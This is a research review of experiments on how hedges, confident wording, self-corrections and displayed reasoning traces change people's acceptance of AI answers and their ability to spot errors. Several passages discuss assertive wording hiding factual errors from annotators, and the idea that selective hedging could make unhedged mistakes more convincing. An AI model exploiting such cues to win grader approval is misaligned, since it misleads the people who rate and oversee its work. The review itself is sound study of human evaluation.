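An explanation may also make an answer more convincing, even when the explanation has almost no content. Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) used roughly this kind of text in *Watching AI Think*, where 234 participants asked a chatbot for help with a habit they wanted to improve and with a difficult feeling. One group received a suggestion without any visible thinking. The other two groups saw a panel showing the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before the suggestion appeared.

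The panel showed the chatbot's aims but no reasoning about the problem. The expertise version promised things like "evidence-based strategies", and the emotional version promised empathy. The researchers generated the suggestions for all three groups with the same prompt, so the display did not affect the quality of the advice.

Ratings of competence did not differ significantly between the groups, averaging 5.58 out of 7 with the expertise display, 5.29 with the emotional display and 5.19 with none. The expertise display did raise scores on a scale called "understanding and trust", from 61.7 to 71.6 out of 100. But three of the four statements on that scale concern whether the chatbot understood the user, and only one concerns trust. The displayed text tended to restate the user's problem. When one participant wrote about feeling guilty for not seeing their parents enough, the display included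 the phrase "managing feelings of guilt". People may have been giving the chatbot credit for appearing to listen.

The comparison with the group that saw no thinking also does not separate the effect of the text from that of a five-second wait. Several participants took the wait as a sign of effort. One remarked that the chatbot "was really processing before responding which gave me confidence". Others were disappointed because the display had led them to expect more than a basic suggestion. One wrote, "The effort displayed did not match the outcome". Visible effort can therefore lower people's opinion of an answer when they notice that it offers little.

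### Ease of reading mistaken for truth

Processing fluency is the ease with which someone takes in information, and people may mistake that ease for a sign of truth. In *Effects of perceptual fluency on judgments of truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B" on a white background. Some statements were in blue or red, which were easy to see, and others were in green, yellow or light blue, which were harder to read. Participants judged the easily visible statements true more often.

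Colour has nothing to do with geography, so the experiment isolates ease of reading better than any change of wording could. *Processing of veracity cues*, a 2025 paper on memory and confidence, describes the effect as independent of whether a statement was true. On that description, ease of reading changed how readily people accepted statements, but not how well they told true ones from false ones.

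The effect of colour contrast on judgements of truth was small, at about 0.13 standard deviations, and may not be reliable. *Revisiting the effect of discrepant perceptual fluency on truth judgments* (Aktepe and Heck, 2025) describes two online experiments based on a 2008 study, which had found that statements seem truer when they are suddenly easier to read than the ones before. Participants read the high-contrast statements faster, which confirms that these were easier to process, but did not judge them truer, whether or not the contrast had just changed. After combining their data with the published studies, Aktepe and Heck concluded that the effect of colour contrast may be less robust than psychologists had thought.

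Changes in wording are a closer match to deliberation markers. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, a literature review, lists an experiment in which people judged rhymed aphorisms to be more accurate than unrhymed ones. Repetition also makes statements seem truer, and the evidence for this is much stronger than for colour. A meta-analysis of 70 studies found an effect of about 0.49 standard deviations.

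Repetition could affect readers' judgements when the AI rechecks an answer without changing it. The coat answer with the reconsideration cue includes the calculation 80 × 1.2 = 96 twice, and a long raw trace may repeat the same answer several times. It is uncertain whether repeating a step within one calculation has the same effect as repeating a separate statement, since a reader may see the repeated step as padding.

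According to *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, the most commonly cited explanation of the repetition effect is that people learn from experience that statements they process easily tend to be true. If so, experience of the opposite pattern should reverse the effect. Unkelbach (2007), in *Reversing the Truth Effect*, tested this with a learning phase in which easily processed statements tended to be false, and the effect did reverse. Participants who learned the new pattern from colour contrast also applied it to statements that were easy to process because they had seen them before. Graders who keep discovering errors in smoothly written answers might likewise come to distrust smooth writing, but only if they find out which answers were wrong.

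The effect of fluency should depend on how signs of deliberation are presented. Short numbered steps can make an answer easier to follow, while hedges add words and false starts interrupt the argument. Fluency should therefore help a tidy summary more than the raw trace behind it.

### Confident speakers

The confidence heuristic is a tendency to believe speakers who sound sure of themselves. It works well when speakers know how reliable they are and say so honestly. It sometimes works for AI models too, since nearly all the unhedged traces Pandey and colleagues collected ended in a correct answer. A grader who relies on the heuristic will rate an answer lower if it contains "I think" or "probably", and higher if it contains boosters such as "clearly". Park and colleagues found that confident wording reduced reports of errors, which fits this prediction.

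A belief in slow thinking could lead graders to favour hedged answers, if they take "I think" as a sign of care. But the slow thinkers whom De Neys and Raoelison described expressed no doubt about their conclusions, and someone can deliberate at length and then sound certain. If a model gave a wrong answer by writing "After checking each step carefully, the answer is clearly £96", it would appeal both to graders who value effort and to those who value assurance.

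A reconsideration cue expresses doubt, but the text after it may remove that doubt. The coat answer continues with "Yes, 80 × 1.2 is 96" and so sounds at least as sure as the plain version. If people follow the confidence heuristic, they should rate an answer lower than the plain version when the model leaves the doubt open, and possibly higher when it confirms its answer.

### Staged second thoughts

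Roman orators used self-correction to win over an audience. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026), an essay on self-correction as a figure of speech, cites a passage from Quintilian's handbook of rhetoric, written in about 95 CE. Quintilian describes speakers who pretend to regret or reconsider something they have just said. This pretence makes a speech seem simple and unprepared, so the judge finds the speaker less calculating.

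The benefit Quintilian describes is seeming sincere, which differs from seeming competent. A grader who believes in slow thinking would value a second look because it suggests care, whereas Quintilian's judge is impressed because the speech seems unplanned. If graders respond as that judge does, reconsideration cues should raise ratings of honesty and trust more than ratings of reasoning ability. However, Quintilian was giving rhetorical advice without experimental evidence.

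Some self-corrections make a claim stronger. In a speech against the conspirator Catiline, Cicero says that the man is still alive, then corrects himself: "Lives? Nay, he even comes into the Senate." Boggia argues that human raters reward models for such corrections because they sound confident. He counts constructions such as "not X, but Y" in texts by people and models, but he doesn't test what raters prefer or count the "wait" of a reasoning trace.

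Boggia also points out that orators learned to correct themselves to gain credibility, while engineers now train models to do it to improve accuracy.

### Predictions for each kind of marker

These explanations lead to different predictions for a grader who can't easily check an answer. The table shows how each marker should change the rating within a content-matched pair. In most cases, a higher rating would reflect acceptance bias rather than a better ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

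Testing hedges is the clearest way to separate the confidence heuristic from the belief in slow thinking. To test reconsideration cues, an experimenter would need to compare responses that recheck an answer and confirm it with responses that recheck it and leave the doubt unresolved, and to ask participants about honesty separately from correctness. Showing each response all at once would rule out waiting time as an explanation.

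| Explanation | Hedges | Stepwise phrasing | Reconsideration cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in slow thinking | Higher if they suggest care | Higher | Higher on hard questions, perhaps lower on easy ones |
| Waiting time read as thought | Little change | Higher if the steps delay the answer | Higher if the second look delays the answer |
| Explanations with little content | Little change | Higher even if the steps explain nothing | Higher even if the model rechecks nothing |
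| Ease of reading | Slightly lower | Higher if the steps are short and clear | Lower if they interrupt, higher if they repeat the answer |
| Confidence heuristic | Lower | No clear prediction | Lower if doubt remains, perhaps higher after a confirmation |
| Apparent sincerity | No clear prediction | No clear prediction | Higher, mainly for honesty and trust |

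## How hedged and confident wording change ratings

Hedges could lower ratings because people take confidence as a sign of correctness (the confidence heuristic), or raise them because people believe in slow thinking and take hedges as a sign of it. In experiments that vary how certain the wording sounds, hedges have mostly made people less willing to accept an answer, even when it was right. Boosters such as "definitely" have often had a smaller effect, partly because people already treat a plain statement as confident.

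### Relying on an answer or looking it up

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tried to isolate the effect of certainty wording by showing people only the start of an AI's reply, such as "I think it's...", without the answer. Each of the 25 participants, all in the United States, saw 106 questions about the capitals of little-known countries. For each question, they chose whether to rely on the AI, named Marvin, or look the answer up later. The phrases were among those that GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models produced most often in 2023.

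Participants relied on 86% of answers with a plain opening, such as "The answer is", 89% of those with a booster (a phrase expressing confidence) and 10% of those with a hedge. The average for hedges comes mostly from strong ones, and milder phrases had very different effects.

| Opening words | Participants who relied on Marvin |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "It could be" | 8% |
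| "Maybe it's" | 16% |
| "It is probable it's" | 24% |
| "I think it's" | 44% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I believe it's" | 64% |
| "It is likely it's" | 68% |
| "Undoubtedly it's" | 84% |
| "I know it's" | 100% |

With 25 participants, each person accounts for 4 percentage points, so small differences between phrases mean little. But "probable" and "likely" differed by 44 points, or 11 people, despite having much the same meaning, so a result for one hedge may not hold for another.

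Such a strong reaction to hedges could still be sensible. Zhou and colleagues also had nine models answer multiple-choice questions, and found that 53% of answers with boosters were correct, compared with 32% of those with hedges. Suppose a person loses as much by relying on a wrong answer as they gain by relying on a right one, and neither loses nor gains by looking it up instead. They then do best by relying on any answer that is more than 50% likely to be right. On these figures, a careful person would always rely on boosted answers and never on hedged ones, even though their accuracy differs by only 21 points.

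Choosing to look an answer up is also different from judging it wrong. If a hedge prompts graders to check the facts, their ratings could become more accurate. A hedge does harm when it leads them to mark the answer down without checking.

### Learning what a hedge is worth

Zhou and colleagues then tested whether people adjust to the way a particular AI uses hedges and boosters. Three new groups of 25 answered 50 questions each. This time they saw Marvin's full answers, half of which were wrong, and received feedback after every decision. They gained a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer and scored nothing for looking the answer up.

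One group saw boosters only with right answers and hedges only with wrong ones. These participants relied on 94% of boosted answers and 7% of hedged ones at the start, and on 99% and about 1% after 20 rounds. Overall, 97% of their decisions were right.

Another group saw five wrong answers with boosters during the first 20 rounds, and relied on those answers 73% of the time. Their decisions were right 76% of the time in those rounds and 86% in the remaining 30, although the wording was reliable by then. They also relied on hedged answers more often than people who had not seen boosters on wrong answers (9% against 3%), even though every hedged answer they saw was wrong. Seeing boosters on wrong answers seems to have made them less sure what hedging meant.

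The last group instead saw five correct answers worded with hedges. Only 66% of their decisions were right in the first 20 rounds, but 98% were right afterwards. Misplaced hedges therefore lowered accuracy more at first, while misplaced boosters lowered it for longer. The scoring may explain some of this, since people lost a point if they trusted a misplaced booster but only missed the chance to gain one if they distrusted a misplaced hedge.

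These scores are probably a little high, because the researchers excluded the lowest-scoring 20% of participants to remove people who weren't trying. The experiment still shows that people can learn to use hedges well when the hedges are reliable and someone tells them which answers were wrong. Annotators who rate responses from several models and don't find out which were wrong have much less opportunity to learn this.

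### Factual errors in assertive answers

Hosking and colleagues asked annotators directly about factual errors and compared their reports with the researchers' own check. Five language models summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do things. A hidden instruction made some of the responses cautious and others authoritative and persuasive. The 1,500 responses also included versions with simpler or more complex language. The rates below leave out refusals.

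| Version | Annotators reported a factual error | Researchers found a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction on tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The annotators reported errors most often in the cautious responses, where the researchers found the fewest, and least often in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. The pattern was similar for a related error, misrepresenting information in the request. Annotators reported it in 8.5% of cautious responses and 2.6% of assertive ones, while the researchers found it in 14.6% and 19.3%.

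Judging from the percentages, the researchers seem to have checked only 48 to 59 responses per version, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% is about two responses. They also acknowledge that their own ratings are not strictly unbiased. This leaves it uncertain whether assertive responses contained more errors than ordinary ones, but annotators clearly missed most of the errors in both.

The annotators had instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, but little time to do so. They earned £0.60 for each pair of responses they checked for every type of error, and their median pay was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on a pair.

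Tone may also have affected ratings by changing annotators' general impression of quality. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed a response that the same model had written for a different request. There is no reason to expect more false statements in these irrelevant responses, but annotators reported more factual errors in them, even though the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Annotators seem to have decided that the response was bad and then assumed that it was inaccurate too.

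A similar effect could explain why assertive responses seemed less repetitive to annotators than they were. The researchers found repetition in 10.5% of them, while annotators reported it in 1.2%. For responses produced without any instruction on tone, the figures were 5.1% and 3.2%. Repetition is visible on the page and doesn't depend on how much the writer knows, so a belief that confident writers are well informed can't easily explain this result. The evidence is weak, though, because 10.5% is only about six responses.

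The hidden instructions changed the content as well as the tone. When asked how to make sloe gin, one model gave a recipe in its ordinary and assertive responses. In its cautious response, it said it knew little about sloe gin and described how to make regular gin instead. An annotator who ignored the hedges could still reasonably mark that response down.

### Whether confident wording hides errors

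Park and colleagues avoided this problem by changing only the certainty words in explanations of moral judgements. Some of the explanations contained a planted error. Each of the 800 participants read one explanation.

| Wording | Reported an error | Agreement with the verdict (1–7) | Trust in the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

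The drop in error reports with confident wording was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for error type and scenario. Hedges raised error reports by only 3.4 points compared with neutral wording, well within the margin of error. The neutral version was itself slightly hedged, with words such as "likely" and "suggests", so the experiment doesn't show how any of the three wordings compares with a plain statement.

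Park and colleagues conclude that confident wording suppresses scrutiny. But their averages appear to include sound explanations. If so, confident wording may just have made people less inclined to report errors, whether or not the explanation was sound.

The following rough estimates are based on the overall drop of 6.5 points in error reports and assume groups of equal size. If confident wording simply raised everyone's threshold for reporting an error, reports would fall by about 4 points for sound explanations and about 7 points for each kind of flawed one. If confident wording only hid real errors, reports would fall by almost 9 points for flawed explanations and stay the same for sound ones.

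The best test is therefore whether people raised fewer false alarms about sound explanations when the wording was confident. Only about 67 people would have read sound explanations in each tone, so the difference between two tones has a margin of error of about 12 points. The experiment is too small to distinguish a drop of 4 points from no drop.

The breakdown by type of error slightly favours Park and colleagues' interpretation. The effect of confident wording was largest for omissions, where the explanation skips a necessary step, whereas a simple change of threshold would have affected omissions, contradictions and inventions about equally. Confident wording could plausibly help a reader pass over a gap without hiding a contradiction. With so few people in each group, this pattern could also be due to chance.

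Participants also tended to report errors when they disliked the conclusion. When an explanation was sound, 4% reported an error if its verdict matched the benchmark's label, compared with 27% if it contradicted the label, although the researchers had checked that the reasoning in the contradicting explanations contained no planted errors. Some of the reports that confident wording prevented may therefore have been false alarms.

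The study found no effect on trust, but it could have missed a small one. Among people who read flawed explanations, those who missed the error gave an average trust rating of 3.12, compared with 1.99 for those who reported it. If confident wording made another 6.5% of readers miss an error, average trust would rise by only about 0.07 points, which is too little for the study to detect.

### One sentence of certainty or doubt

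Models sometimes put doubt in a separate sentence instead of hedging individual claims. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) ended written rationales with a confident sentence ("I feel very certain about how I think about this question"), a doubtful one ("I'm somewhat hesitant about how I think about this question"), or no added sentence. Half of the rationales were correct and half contained a mistake. Each of 68 participants judged six answers, one for each combination of ending and correctness.

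| | Accepted the answer | Trust in the information (1–5) | Confidence in own decision (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain sentence | 96% | 4.14 | 5.96 |
| No sentence | 91% | 3.97 | 5.59 |
| Doubtful sentence | 84% | 3.75 | 5.31 |
| Correct rationale | 94% | 4.09 | 5.77 |
| Flawed rationale | 86% | 3.81 | 5.47 |

In this experiment, the doubtful sentence lowered acceptance by 7 percentage points compared with no sentence, about as much as a flaw in the rationale, which lowered it by 8 points compared with a correct one. These differences are small, since 7 points is about 10 of the 136 decisions in each group, but trust and confidence also fell.

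One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast. The AI correctly answered that it isn't, and the flawed rationale placed Miami in California but still reached the same conclusion. Many participants must have known the answer already. When an answer is correct, rejecting it is a mistake however bad the reasoning is, so participants' judgements can only become less accurate with doubtful wording and more accurate with confident wording. To test whether confident wording makes people accept wrong answers, the experiment would have needed wrong answers as well as flawed rationales.

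The averages also don't show whether the confident sentence made people overlook the mistake in a flawed rationale. Sun and colleagues give averages only for each factor on its own, and answering this question would require separate results for flawed rationales with and without the sentence.

### Hedges on right and wrong answers

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) gives the most direct evidence that hedges can make people judge right answers less favourably. The experiment used recordings of a puzzle in which a person describes a piece and an AI tries to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The person can't see which piece the AI has chosen and has to judge from its message whether the choice is right. In these recordings, the AI chose the right piece only about 36% of the time.

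The 210 participants took the place of the person giving instructions. They rated how likely it was that the AI had chosen correctly, and decided whether to accept its choice, undo it, ask for an explanation or give a more specific instruction. Each participant saw one version of the AI's messages.

Some people saw the original messages, and others saw messages with a precise description of the chosen piece. Two further versions added hedges to those descriptions. In the targeted version, the researchers hedged about half of the wrong choices and none of the right ones, which they could do only because they knew which choices were wrong. In the self-hedged version, the same kind of hedge appeared whenever the AI's uncertainty, measured separately, was above a fixed level. A real product could use this second method.

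| Version | Right choices accepted | Wrong choices accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 0.02 | −0.79 |
| Description added | 78.6% | 57.1% | 0.61 | −0.49 |
| Description and targeted hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 0.98 | −0.14 |
| Description and self-hedging | 60.1% | 50.2% | 0.25 | −0.13 |

The last two columns show discrimination and acceptance bias, calculated from the average shares. Compared with descriptions alone, both kinds of hedging made participants less ready to accept the AI's choices, by almost the same amount. Participants also rated the AI as sounding about equally sure in both versions (58.5 and 56.6 out of 100, compared with 85.7 for descriptions alone). But discrimination rose when the hedges appeared only on wrong choices and dropped when they followed the AI's own uncertainty.

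Targeted hedges worked about as well as letting participants see the AI's board. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong choices was 37.3 points with targeted hedges and 34.8 points with a visible board. The difference in this gap between targeted hedges and self-hedging was statistically significant. The gap was also smaller with self-hedging than with descriptions alone, but that difference was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that self-hedging is worse than no hedging.

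Self-hedging did badly because the AI's uncertainty was a poor guide to its mistakes. The AI hedged 29 wrong choices and 13 right ones, so 69% of its hedged choices were wrong, compared with about 64% of all choices. By Bayes' rule, a hedge should lower the odds that a choice is right only slightly, to about 0.8 times their previous value.

Participants reacted much more strongly than that when a hedge fell on a right choice. They accepted the 13 right choices that the AI hedged 49% of the time, compared with 87% when other participants saw the same choices described without a hedge. The average rating of how likely the choice was to be right fell from 82 to 59 out of 100, which multiplies the odds by about 0.3. Some people who didn't accept a choice may only have wanted an explanation, but the lower ratings show that participants also thought the hedged choices less likely to be right.

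For the 29 wrong choices with a hedge, acceptance fell less, from 57% to 41%. This may be because wrong choices often failed to match the instruction, so many participants already doubted them, while acceptance of right choices started higher and had more room to fall. Poelitz and colleagues describe the result for the 13 right choices without testing its significance. Across all right choices, hedged or not, acceptance was 18.4 points lower with self-hedging than with descriptions alone (p = 0.09), which is suggestive but not conclusive.

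Hedges may also affect how people judge the messages around them. In the targeted version, acceptance of unhedged wrong choices fell from 51% to 37%, perhaps because seeing the AI express doubt elsewhere made participants more careful. In the self-hedged version, it rose from 56% to 62%, possibly because the missing hedge reassured participants. The researchers did not test either change on its own. If the second effect is real, a model that hedges only some of its mistakes could make the others more convincing.

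### Mild and first-person hedges

The openings that Zhou and colleagues tested offer little support for the idea that mild hedges make an answer more credible by making the AI seem honest. Participants relied on 86% of plain statements. They relied on 92% of those that began "With pretty high certainty it's", which leaves a little room for doubt, but with 25 participants that difference amounts to fewer than two people. Other mild hedges, such as "It's most likely" and "I'm pretty confident it's", reached 84%. First-person wording gave no consistent advantage. Participants relied on "I think it's" (44%) more often than "It is possible it's" (20%) but less often than "It is likely it's" (68%).

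First-person hedges may also help people by making them more careful. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered experiment with 404 participants. According to the paper's summary, participants overrelied on the AI less often and gave more accurate answers when it expressed uncertainty about medical questions, particularly in the first person. Poelitz and colleagues say the same experiment found that hedges lowered acceptance without improving accuracy. The two accounts differ on whether the hedges improved accuracy, but hedges did not make the AI more persuasive in either.

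Hedges can help people judge answers more accurately when they reflect real differences in reliability. The puzzle experiment showed this with targeted hedges, which appeared mostly on wrong answers. UC Irvine (2025) also reports that adding uncertainty phrases to a model's responses can help users judge accuracy.

An apparent exception is *Confronting verbalized uncertainty* (Xu, Song and Lee, 2025), which Sun and colleagues cite. Its 156 participants played the word-guessing game Codenames with simulated advice from a language model. Advice with a medium level of uncertainty led to more trust, more satisfaction and better performance than advice with a high or low level. The medium version seems to have been plain text. If so, the result shows that plain wording did better than both hedges and boosters, not that a mild hedge beats a confident statement. It would then agree with the other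 experiments about hedges, but not with Sun and colleagues' finding that a confident sentence raised trust.

A clearer exception is *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), which compared ways of showing people how uncertain a model was. Marking uncertainty on individual words or parts of words increased agreement with the AI but did not help people detect errors. Showing uncertainty for the whole answer did not increase agreement but made people less confident in their own final answers.

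These displays of uncertainty may not affect readers in the same way as hedging phrases. One possible explanation is that marking a few words as doubtful makes the rest look reliable. If hedges in a reasoning trace have a similar effect, an "I think" beside one minor step could make readers more confident in the steps without one. In the coat example, a model might write "I think the discount was 20%", which is easy to confirm from the question, and then state the faulty method without a hedge. The experiments on hedging phrases did not test this possibility because they did not vary which step carried the hedge.

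Several participants in Sun and colleagues' study said they valued explicit statements of uncertainty, and one said these statements "allowed me to see how much I could trust the AI". On average, though, participants were less likely to accept an answer when the AI expressed doubt. These findings are compatible, since someone can appreciate a warning and act on it. But if developers ask users whether they want an AI to admit uncertainty, the answers may be more favourable than users' ratings of hedged responses. Zhou and colleagues found a similar penalty for hedges in the preference data that developers use for training.

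## How showing the reasoning steps changes acceptance of answers

Showing the reasoning adds a whole argument to an answer, while a hedge changes only a few words. The argument can improve discrimination if graders check the steps, or just increase acceptance bias if they believe the answer because it comes with an argument. In most experiments comparing answers with and without reasoning, the reasoning made people more trusting or more willing to agree. Fewer experiments show whether it also helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, and their results are mixed.

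### Persuasion and information

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge AI answers to problems from JEE-Advanced, a mathematics, physics and chemistry exam for entry to engineering courses in India. The participants had finished secondary school, so they could follow an argument about an integral but probably couldn't solve problems at this level or check the answers themselves. Each saw eight problems with answers from DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus for each correct judgement.

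The researchers assigned 25 people to each of five displays. One group saw only the answer. Each of the other four groups also saw R1's full reasoning trace, a summary of that trace, an explanation of why the answer was correct, or a pair of arguments for and against it. A separate model wrote the explanations and the paired arguments after R1 had answered.

| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
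|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Explanation in favour | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

The last two columns apply the signal detection formulas to the acceptance rates. People who saw only the answer could barely tell right answers from wrong ones (d′ = 0.16). With the full trace, d′ rose to 0.57, because acceptance of right answers went up by 14.6 points while acceptance of wrong ones hardly changed. The criterion c also became more negative. It measures the threshold's distance from the midpoint between people's average impressions of right and wrong answers, and that midpoint rises when right answers look better. This change therefore doesn't mean that people became more lenient towards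 wrong answers.

Palod and colleagues nonetheless call traces "persuasive but not informative", and write that traces increase acceptance whether or not the answer is correct. Their figures don't fit this description, since a purely persuasive trace would have raised acceptance of wrong answers too. False trust, which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest when participants saw only the answer (47.3%) and lower when they also saw the trace (41.9%). The researchers attribute the higher figure to participants' limited knowledge, but they wanted to test explanations on people with limited knowledge.

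The sample is too small for firm conclusions. Each acceptance rate rests on about 100 judgements. Even if the judgements were independent, the 14.6-point rise would have a margin of error of 13 points, and the true change for wrong answers could be anywhere from a 14-point fall to a 14-point rise. The increase in d′ is smaller than its margin of error, which is about 0.5. The real margins are wider, because each person made several judgements and four of each person's eight problems were the same for everyone. Traces may therefore have led people to accept more wrong answers even though the experiment did not detect it.

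The researchers favour showing arguments for and against an answer, which they describe as the only display that genuinely improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But by d′, a measure of that ability, the full trace did about as well. The two displays differed more in how many answers people accepted overall, which was 57.3% with the paired arguments and 64.5% with the trace. The paired arguments would be the better choice where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

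Participants had also said beforehand whether they could solve each problem. When they said they couldn't, 58.9% of their judgements were correct with the trace and 46.7% with the answer alone. When they thought they might solve it with more time, the figures were 61.7% and 47.4%. When they claimed to know the answer immediately, they did worse with the trace (63.6%) than without it (80.0%). These groups are small, since about 200 judgements were split three ways, but the trace seems to have helped people who didn't already know the answer, including those who said they couldn't solve the problem.

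One possible explanation is that people who can't solve a problem can still follow a solution. Another is that wrong traces look different. Lee and colleagues found that models' wrong traces tend to be longer and to contain more changes of strategy, and a reader could notice both without understanding the chemistry. A summary removes most of these signs, and d′ was lower with the summary than with the full trace, though the difference is well within the margin of error. Palod and colleagues did not test this second explanation.

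### When the reasoning convinces people

After each verdict, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether the reasoning helped them understand how the model reached its answer. The percentages in the paper imply the following counts for the full trace.

| Reader's opinion of the trace | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 0.20 |
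| Not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) | 0.82 |

When readers found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted nearly every answer, whether right or wrong. They were much more selective when they found the trace unhelpful.

However, a helpful-sounding trace may not have caused the acceptance. Readers were asked whether the trace was helpful after they had given their verdict, so some may have called it helpful because they had already accepted the answer. Readers also called the trace helpful 62% of the time when the answer was right and 51% of the time when it was wrong. This difference accounts for part of the trace's overall value, but it can't be seen when helpful and unhelpful traces are shown in separate rows.

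People called the one-sided explanation helpful in 83.0% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the trace. But another model wrote the explanation after the answer was produced, so it played no part in producing that answer. People's satisfaction with an account of how an AI reached its answer is therefore a poor sign that the account is accurate.

A larger experiment, reported in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), found clearer evidence of persuasion. The 308 participants saw difficult questions with prepared responses from a fictional AI, some right and some wrong. The responses varied in whether they included an explanation and whether they included links to sources. Explanations made people rely more on the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. They also made people more confident and less likely to want to ask a follow-up question.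 Links to sources increased reliance on right answers less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones.

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. People relied on those answers less than on wrong answers with a consistent explanation or no explanation. Kim and colleagues did not add the contradictions, which came from the models that wrote the responses, so the three questions may have differed from the others in some other way. The result agrees with the study by Sun and colleagues, in which a mistake in the rationale lowered acceptance by 8 points.

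The type of explanation may partly explain the disagreement about wrong answers. Theta's explanations gave supporting details, many of which a reader who doesn't know the subject has to take on trust. A derivation gives the reader more to test, because each line should follow from the one before. Chance could also explain the disagreement, because few people saw each display in the exam experiment.

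### Advice from an AI that lacks a key fact

People sometimes know something relevant that the AI doesn't. Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, studied this situation in an experiment where 752 participants played hiring managers. After studying ten past decisions, they judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, participants and the AI both had scores for education and experience. For the other 20, participants also had a score for personality fit, which carried the most weight in the formula for the right answers. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this score.

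For each candidate, participants first decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. One group saw no reasoning, one saw a single reason for the recommendation, and one saw three reasons.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, same information | Agreement with the AI, participant knows more |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% |
| One reason | 90.0% | 81.3% |
| Three reasons | 90.7% | 81.7% |

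When participants knew more than the AI, showing one reason raised agreement with it by 4 percentage points. The other two reasons added less than half a point. Among the first 20 candidates the effects were smaller, and the increase from a single reason was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.053). The group shown no reasoning watched a spinner labelled "AI is thinking" for as long as the single reason took to appear, so waiting time doesn't explain that reason's effect.

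Agreeing more with an AI can improve decisions. The researchers designed the first phase so that the AI would be more accurate than people working alone, and the additional agreement improved decisions slightly. In the second phase the AI's advice ignored the best predictor, so people had less reason to follow it. Having that predictor raised participants' accuracy by 18.2 points when they saw no reasoning, 16.2 points when they saw one reason and 15.0 points when they saw three.

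Chen and colleagues conclude that the reasoning displaced participants' own knowledge. But these figures measure improvement from the first phase to the second, and reasoning slightly raised accuracy in the first phase. Participants who saw it therefore had less room to improve, which may explain part of the difference.

The researchers had a model condense Gemini 2.5 Pro's reasoning into points that supported the final recommendation, so participants didn't read the raw trace in this study, either. For the longer version, the researchers asked for a first-person narrative, "as if you are figuring things out in the moment". For the shorter one, they required a clear decision and gave "difficult to decide" as an example of what to avoid. Chen and colleagues had suggested that inconsistencies and signs of uncertainty in a model's reasoning might help users, but these instructions would have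 removed most of them. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a tidy, one-sided account of someone thinking. Summaries in commercial products may be closer to that account than to a raw trace.

### Trust, scores and self-assessment

Seeing an AI's reasoning can also change how people feel about the AI without improving their work. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) had 559 people solve ten logic problems like those in the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Participants had to consult a chatbot at least once for each problem before answering. The researchers chose problems on which their two models each scored 5 out of 10, so a person who copied all of the chatbot's answers would also have scored 5.

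| | Answer alone | Answer with summary | Full trace before answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate of their score | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI (1–5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The clearest comparison is between the first two groups, because GPT-5 produced the answers for both. The summary raised trust by 0.22 points but did not significantly change scores. The groups' tasks also differed slightly, because after every problem, people who saw summaries had to rate how useful the reasoning was, which may have drawn their attention to it.

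Full traces raised trust by a similar amount but lowered scores by 0.72 of a problem. The reason is unclear because two other things changed with the trace. GPT-5 supplies only summaries of its reasoning, so the researchers used the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b for this group. The two models scored the same on the ten problems, but one model's explanations of its wrong answers may have been more persuasive than the other's. Participants in this group also saw the final answer only if they pressed a button. Fernandes and colleagues intended the button to make people think for themselves, and argue that if it had any effect, it should have raised scores. But it could have lowered them if some people misread the trace and never looked at the answer.

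Participants who saw only the answer beat the AI's own score by 1.18 problems, while those who saw full traces beat it by 0.46. If the traces caused this drop, they may have done so by leading people to copy the AI more. The researchers sorted participants' descriptions of how they had used the chatbot and found that 35.3% of the full-trace group had relied on it as their main source of answers, compared with 27.5% of the summary group. However, the paper gives total scores and doesn't separate the problems the AI got right from those it got wrong, so the drop could also have occurred because long traces confused people about answers that were right.

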